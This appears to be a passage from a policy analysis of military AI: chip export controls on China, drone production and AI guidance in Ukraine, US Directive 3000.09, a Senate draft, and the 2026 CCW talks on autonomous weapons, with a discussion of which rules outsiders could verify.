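China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips last year, and China can build a data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Nvidia's latest chips also do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews.

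High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Nvidia would then have about 100 times Huawei's total computing power in 2028 (11 × 9), so Huawei can't catch up just by making more memory.

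The United States doesn't control the whole supply either. American companies design most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off the input in which the United States has its largest lead.

### The US chip rule of 19 November 2026

The United States had tried to keep advanced chips out of China with export controls, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says its new rule should stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

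Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

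ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, but a third of the power it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, every tenth of this rented capacity blocked by the rule would delay China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to block about half of the rented capacity to cause the six-month delay in the title.

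That may be optimistic. The rule exempts computers that only recommend content, and one company with two large sites in Malaysia gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also points out that the rule doesn't cover Chinese firms renting chips inside the United States, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

The effect on Chinese weapons would be indirect. An army is unlikely to run its targeting software on rented computers in Malaysia, but it might use a model that a Chinese company had trained there.

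### Strong models

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in models than in chips. Heffernan cites the Stanford AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. The index gives the difference as 2.7 per cent. On the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

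People's preferences between chatbot answers are weak evidence of how well a model would find targets or plan an operation. A joint US–UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks. The Institute for Progress estimates the overall American lead at about six and a half months. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

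For other countries, it matters more that Kimi K3's maker has published its weights, the numbers that define the trained model. A defence ministry that can't train such a model can download one and run it on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw it. The best models are scarce, and American companies decide who may use them, but any state with the necessary computers and engineers can run models that are somewhat less capable.

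### Drone factories and Chinese parts

Ukraine and Russia, rather than the United States, publish the largest figures for small military drones. Nearly all of them come from people involved in the war:

| Drones | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine, all types** | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | President Zelensky, July 2026 |
| **Ukraine, FPV** | Capacity of over 8 million a year | Ukraine's security council |
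| **Ukraine, FPV** | 8–9 million planned for 2026 | A serving soldier and former member of parliament |
| **Russia, FPV** | Capacity of over 15,000 a day, or about 5.5 million a year | A Russian first deputy prime minister, June 2026 |
| **Russia, Geran long-range** | About 5,800 a month, or 70,000 a year | Ukrainian military intelligence, August 2026 |
| **Russia, Geran long-range** | 36,000 a year | Politico |
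| **Russia, Shahed-type, including decoys** | Over 100,000 ordered for 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence |

The Ukrainian totals come from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) and *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026). Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi* compares the two countries' FPV capacity. LB.ua's *Росія замовила понад 100 тисяч "Шахедів" на 2026 рік* (2026) reports Russia's Shahed order, and its *Проблема швидкості* (2026) gives the figures for the Geran, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed.

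Capacity, orders and output are different things, and both governments benefit from reporting large numbers. Ukraine wants its allies to pay for more drones, while Russia wants to show that sanctions have failed. The two estimates of Geran output differ by a factor of almost two. Ukraine's purchases seem to be growing fast. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the defence ministry rose almost 3.7 times, though production may not have grown at the same rate.

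Even if the true totals are half as large, they are far larger than recent American orders. UA.News reports that the Pentagon ordered another 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company. Ukraine would make that many in less than an hour and a half at a rate of 8.5 million a year. The United States is buying small drones from Ukraine even though it accounts for a third of the world's military spending and Ukraine for 3 per cent.

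Factories that assemble drones are easy to set up, and more than 160 Ukrainian companies make first-person-view (FPV) drones, but the supply of parts is harder to replace. Small military drones use much the same motors, batteries and cameras as civilian ones, and China is the main producer of these parts. LB.ua reports that most components of the Geran-5, a new jet-powered version of Russia's Geran drone, are Chinese. Russia also depends on Western technology. Ukrainian intelligence says that many critical parts, including some for navigation, come from American and European companies. SIPRI notes that sanctions have forced Russia to find new routes for such imports, often at higher prices.

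China can therefore affect both sides' production. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* says, without giving a source, that China tried to help Russia by no longer sending drone components to Ukraine, but that Ukraine quickly found other suppliers. It also says that at least 70 per cent of Ukrainian drones are "built entirely in Ukraine", though a drone assembled there may still contain foreign motors or chips. If the account is right, losing Chinese parts slowed Ukraine's production but did not stop it. A country at peace, with fewer drone makers and less urgency, might take much longer to adapt.

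The AI in these drones is cheap. It usually comes as a module with a camera and a chip, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. One Ukrainian company mass-produces a navigation module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. That would add 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a $500 drone. Despite the sanctions, Russia put machine vision into the Geran-4, which it first used in May 2026. The data-centre part of the November chip rule has no effect on modules like these.

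### How well AI guidance works in Ukraine

The evidence usually cited for these modules is a CSIS estimate that success rates are 70–80 per cent with AI guidance and 10–20 per cent without it. Nearly every article that gives these figures takes them from the same study, so the repetition adds no support. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025). The estimate may still be right, but neither she nor the people interviewed were disinterested.

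A more recent test gives some independent support, although the Ukrainian defence ministry and its technology agency, Brave1, ran it. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed and received a recommendation that the military buy their modules.

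If attempts are independent, a module that hits with probability *p* passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A module that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass 84 per cent of the time, so about six of seven such modules should pass, and six did. A module that hits 15 per cent of the time would pass only 6 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with the CSIS range for AI-guided drones but can't confirm it, because even if all seven modules hit only 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least six would pass is nearly one in four.

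The test conditions also differed from combat. The published account doesn't mention jamming, smoke or soldiers shooting at the drones. No human pilots flew the same course for comparison. Brave1 says it wants to spread the technology as widely as possible, so it had an interest in good results. The test still suggests progress, because Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* earlier reported that such drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

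The ministry and Brave1 also say that the number of AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without the starting number, it is unclear whether AI now guides a large share of all strikes. If its share rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent, for example, human pilots would still guide the other 95 per cent.

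CSIS found that the software typically doesn't carry out a whole attack by itself, so its hit rate may make it seem more capable than it is. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert says that a drone flying 200 kilometres without contact could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side, so he expects operators to remain necessary. Even with better terminal guidance, forces still need intelligence about where the enemy is.

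### Combat data and skilled people

Countries at war have the most combat data, whether or not they are rich. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026. The number may be inflated, but even a tenth of it would give engineers data from 20,000 strikes in a month, many with video from the drone's own camera. Ukraine has used such data to retrain vision models that anyone can download. According to The Decoder, the range at which Ukraine's software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre.

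Russia has comparable material from the same war, and the United States and Israel have records from Iran. China, which has the second most computing power, has not fought a major war since 1979. It can watch published footage and build simulations, but it lacks its own records of what a sensor detected and what the resulting strike hit.

Combat data are scarce, and no useful table of national shares exists. A million clips of tanks in Ukrainian fields might be of little use in a naval war around Taiwan. A rich country with the right allies can get combat data without going to war. The Kyiv Independent reports that Britain signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop swarms of AI drones.

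Skilled people are even harder to count. Heffernan reports that China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, while private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's total. Neither comparison shows how many good engineers work on weapons, because a patent may have no military use and much of the investment pays for buildings and chips.

The skill needed also varies by job. Flying an AI-guided drone takes little training, but engineers still have to retrain its model when the enemy changes camouflage. An army may need only a few dozen of these engineers for a drone that thousands of soldiers fly, while a large command system requires specialists throughout the force. Small states can probably find engineers for the drone more easily than specialists for the command system.

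### Which kind of system matters more in war

Large command systems need most of the scarce inputs, while small guided weapons need cheap modules, common parts and briefly trained soldiers, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict. Whether AI concentrates coercive capacity therefore depends partly on which kind of system decides wars.

The war with Iran supports the case for large systems. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, far from its own territory, and Iran could do nothing similar. But most of that advantage existed before AI. According to SIPRI, the United States spent about 129 times as much on its armed forces in 2025 as Iran did. Maven would have been of little use without the missiles and aircraft that the money bought. Iran's drones did damage in return but couldn't prevent or end the attack.

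In Ukraine, small drones have had more influence on the fighting. The soldier interviewed by UA.News says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of people to, often, only a few, because Ukrainian drones watch the front line and attack anyone who moves. StrategyPage's claim that drones killed or wounded nearly 30,000 Russians in June warrants caution, but the change in Russian tactics suggests that drones have had a large effect. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold most of its line while spending less than half as much as Russia, but they haven't allowed either country to force the other to surrender.

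Ukraine also shows that the two kinds of system work together. Brigade commanders follow the fighting on screens, and the drones would find far fewer targets without this shared picture. Delta, Ukraine's own command platform, combines reports from many sources, including a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres, with stations that cost around $500 each. Delta suggests that a medium-sized state can build a useful command system without anything like Colossus 2, although it doesn't give Ukraine the global reach of the US military.

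Large systems seem to matter most for fast, long-range attacks, and small weapons for holding ground or inflicting losses on an attacker trying to take it. If so, AI increases the lead that the United States, and to a lesser extent China, has in compelling distant countries by force, but it also makes many weaker countries harder to conquer. Military spending can't show which effect is larger, and no government publishes the figures on AI-enabled forces needed to compare them.

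Both effects depend on supplies that a few countries can interrupt. The United States can refuse export licences for chips, and China can withhold motors and batteries. A state that relies on cheap drones is safer from its neighbours only as long as it can replace the thousands it loses each week.

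## Whether existing law and military policy are enough

The United States and Russia think existing law is enough, while most states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Rules about how an army uses AI are harder to enforce than limits on who can get chips or drone motors. Customs officers can inspect shipments, but the army usually holds the evidence of whether it has obeyed the rules.

### The case for existing law

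According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats at the UN talks argue that the law of war already requires human judgement in the decisions that matter most: distinguishing soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. They add that a fixed standard of control would handicap armies whose enemies ignored it, and that the people who approve and use a weapon remain responsible for it even without such a standard.

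Supporters of a treaty see gaps in accountability because existing law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN's group of experts, summarised their view this way in March, according to bdnews24 (2026).

Both sides agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. It requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must spend on a target or how well anyone must understand the software. One army could give its officers ten minutes for each target and another ten seconds, and both could claim to obey the law.

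The argument about enemies is weaker than it looks, since a treaty would also bind any enemy that joined it. The argument is convincing only if an enemy could join and then cheat undetected.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires engineers to verify the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, and lawyers to review it.

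Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need this approval, and neither do supervised defences such as the Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement if the military need is urgent.

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits (Breaking Defense). Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

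Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The United States answers that the level should vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A gun that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. This is a good reason not to set one standard for all weapons, but each kind of weapon could still have its own minimum. *Human Responsibility Retained*, which is broadly sympathetic to the American position, recommends something similar, with minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions.

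The sentence about judgement also concerns design, so a weapon that lets its operator study each target would meet the requirement even if the operator's unit allowed only five seconds to do so. The directive separately requires people who use such weapons to take appropriate care, but it does not specify how much time they must have to study a target.

Some military software falls outside the directive. The directive has never covered cyber operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Because it is a weapons policy, it also doesn't govern software that proposes targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. This gap matters because the best-documented disputes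 over AI targeting, about Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran, concern this kind of software.

Another weakness, according to Tan, is that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy prevent the military from using them that way. The military could therefore start using them autonomously without buying or building anything, and an observer might see no difference.

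### An unpublished doctrine and an overdue update

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees the human moving from in the loop to on the loop. Its new chapter on the future of targeting says that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", in a passage quoted by Bloomberg News.

The doctrine also says that commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes, and that the armed forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon approved it within weeks of announcing its inquiry into the Minab strike, but it isn't clear whether the war influenced the text. A Joint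 Staff spokesperson described the revision as the result of a multi-year process.

None of this authorises a particular weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx unless "AI" excludes software that follows rules written by engineers.

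The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. The latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders know about the change only because reporters obtained the new one.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending, and by early December no new version was public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the policy without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

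Congressional Democrats feared that the administration would use the update to weaken safety procedures and human involvement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update could also strengthen them, for instance by covering targeting software.

### The Senate committee's draft rules

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive at any time, but changing a statute takes a vote in Congress. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would put many of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

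The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in an attack or end it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These rules apply to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could cover some of the software the directive leaves out.

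The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The requirement to be able to end an attack could be strict or loose. If a person must be able to stop every attack, the rule excludes drones designed to keep going when an enemy jams them, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop. Operating despite jamming is the main reason for putting AI on a small drone. If a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour is enough, the rule allows most of these drones. A timer would satisfy Wood's idea of control before launch, but it wouldn't protect people the drone attacked before the hour was up.

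The draft tells the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. As described, the ban on launch decisions wouldn't stop AI from advising the president, so Erskine and Miller's doubts about the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi apply to this ban too.

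Congress had not passed the final defence bill by 3 December, so the committee's rules had no legal force. Both chambers have to approve the same text, and negotiators could still weaken the rules or drop them.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Talks under the CCW produced a text on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It is a non-binding set of "elements" for a future instrument. In den Bosch outlined it the following week in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterizes autonomous weapons and contains prohibitions based on the law of war, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility.

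The July draft had gone further, requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the last week of talks, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that removed all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version also leaves out ethical considerations and references to design and development. It covers only the law of war instead of all international law, so it excludes human rights law, which governs police and border guards.

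Of the four terms, traceability may be the greatest loss for accountability, because better records are the remedy that critics and defenders of these weapons come closest to agreeing on. In den Bosch said that the measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, so the idea of predictability partly remains.

The United States also made a concession. In March its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", but in September it accepted "control and human judgment". Italy's delegate understood this control as something people can exercise directly or indirectly, and Türkiye stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. States that disagree about how much control is necessary can therefore all accept the text.

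According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, In den Bosch also recorded an understanding that the characterization depends on what a system can do, and the group had considered and rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself would be covered even if its owner's policy required an operator's approval. That would include the weapons Tan describes, which the Pentagon labels semi-autonomous.

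### Two rules the Red Cross wanted

Much of the agreed text restates existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two rules that would have added to that law.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces and armed groups would get hold of these weapons.

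The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but an ordinary bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon given its target profile in the morning might not detect that change by the afternoon. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained this restriction, but it was gone by July.

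A clause in the December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) would prohibit states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. Almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, for example against a warship far from other vessels, so a state could keep nearly every weapon it owned.

### The November conference

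The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

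Early on 21 November the members agreed to mandate the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, so it could still become a binding protocol (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)).

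Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for more time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Detailed technical work would be useful whatever form the instrument takes, but it delays a decision while armies buy the weapons. Panama saw so little value in another round of discussion that it wanted to cut the annual meetings to five days at most unless there was a mandate to negotiate.

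Opposition also comes from countries that campaigners don't usually name. Türkiye said that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument, and India asked for more deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

Several figures for support are in circulation, and they measure different things:

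| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| **163** | A resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, calling for negotiation of an instrument |
| **More than 95** | A treaty, in statements at the November conference, as counted by Stop Killer Robots |
| **76** | Moving to negotiations on a binding instrument, by early September |

The 163 states make up about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, but a government can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without committing itself to a binding one. Of the 76, 70 belong to the CCW, where they make up 55 per cent of the 128 members. That majority can't adopt a proposal on its own, because the CCW works by consensus and a single objection can block it.

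Supporters of a treaty could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or hold them independently, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This could produce a stricter text, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but warned against leaving the CCW, because it includes the major military powers. Leaving is easier to justify if the aim is to stigmatise the weapons, since a treaty can do that without every major power. Restraining the armies most likely to use the weapons soon would require at least some of their governments to join.

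### How Chinese policy differs

China has taken a position between the two sides. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, but noted that China wanted the law to cover only their use. Such a ban would let every state develop, stockpile and train with the weapons, so it would depend on all of them choosing not to use the weapons in a war.

A working paper that China submitted to the talks in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a ban would not cover a drone with an off switch. It would also restrict China very little, because few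 armies would want a weapon with all five features.

At the UN, China has been less openly opposed to new rules than the United States or Russia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that those two countries both voted against two General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2025, while China voted against neither. In September 2026 China's delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, without saying whether the rules should be binding.

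China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. American policy is vague on the central point, but anyone can read it, compare versions and object to changes in wording. Outsiders have much less information about what approvals a Chinese autonomous weapon needs.

### What the public accepts

Campaigners for a treaty often appeal to public opposition to "killer robots". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) tested how far that opposition extends by surveying 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either supported a decision, acted with a human in the loop or acted autonomously.

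Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China and the United States. But people drew few distinctions among the other uses, and the researchers describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive".

The belief that AI is generally beneficial was the strongest predictor of support for military AI, followed by hawkish foreign policy views. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly when the AI was lethal and fully autonomous. Slightly surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity, though the survey can't establish what caused these attitudes.

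These results support a narrow treaty against machines that kill without human approval. They give less support to limits on software like Maven, which leaves the decision to a person. Most respondents would probably consider it one of the more acceptable uses. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, before the war with Iran and the strike on the Minab school, so opinion may have changed since.

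### Which rules an outsider could check

A rule restrains a government more if someone else can find out whether it has broken it. Legislators and auditors may be able to demand military records, while foreign governments, reporters and victims' families usually can't. They would be able to check different things:

| Rule | With access to military records | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate human judgement** (Directive 3000.09) | Can see how long approvals took, but has no minimum to compare them with | Can't check |
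| **Testing and legal review** (Directive 3000.09) | Can confirm that they took place and read the results | Can't check unless the Pentagon publishes them |
| **A means to stop an attack** (Senate draft) | Can test the weapon | Can sometimes examine a captured one |
| **Target records and incident repository** (Senate draft) | Can compare the entries with known strikes | Can't check unless someone releases them |
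| **No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons** (Senate draft) | Can inspect procedures and software, with the highest clearance | Can't check |
| **Control and human judgement** (Geneva text) | Has no agreed minimum to apply | Can't check |
| **No autonomous weapons that target people** (ICRC proposal) | Can inspect target profiles | Can sometimes find evidence in a captured weapon |

Records would make the biggest difference to people who have access to them. If an army approved 1,000 strikes and skipped a required check in 5 per cent of them, an auditor who examined 50 approvals at random would have a more than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But this works only if the rule defines the check. An auditor can establish whether an officer opened the original image, but not whether the officer's judgement was "appropriate".

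The auditor also needs access to the records. The Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab from Congress for months, and it might also withhold the contents of an incident repository that only it could read.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because no government will let a rival inspect the software that controls them. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against one of the 2025 resolutions, which called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution was broader than the Senate's ban on AI launch decisions, so a state could vote against it and still intend to leave launch decisions to a person. However, its rivals would have no way to verify that intention.

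A foreign government's best evidence about a conventional weapon may be one that has crashed or failed to explode. Engineers could look for a data link and, if they got past any encryption, examine the target profile. But a profile that includes people doesn't prove that the weapon is designed to attack them, because a drone must also recognise people to avoid them. Anews notes that public information often can't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Wreckage rarely shows this either, since an officer may have chosen the target before launch.

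Inspecting weapons before a war would be more reliable, but Türkiye has said that nothing in the Geneva text should require states to share source code or training data. Other arms exporters are likely to agree. Even if inspectors saw the code, they would be checking only one version, and the army could install another the next day.

These problems weaken the case for a treaty built around human control, but they don't strengthen the case for relying on existing law. A foreign government also can't see whether an officer took the feasible precautions it requires. The problems are a reason to prefer rules about things that people outside the army can observe, such as what a weapon hit.

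Outsiders could partly check compliance with the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. If a drone destroys a bus, reporters can photograph the bus. The state could still reply that a person had approved the strike, so a treaty would need to require the state to produce the record of that approval. The record would include the officer's name, the time of approval and the information the officer saw. Some of that would be sensitive, but it would reveal much less about the weapon than its source code would.
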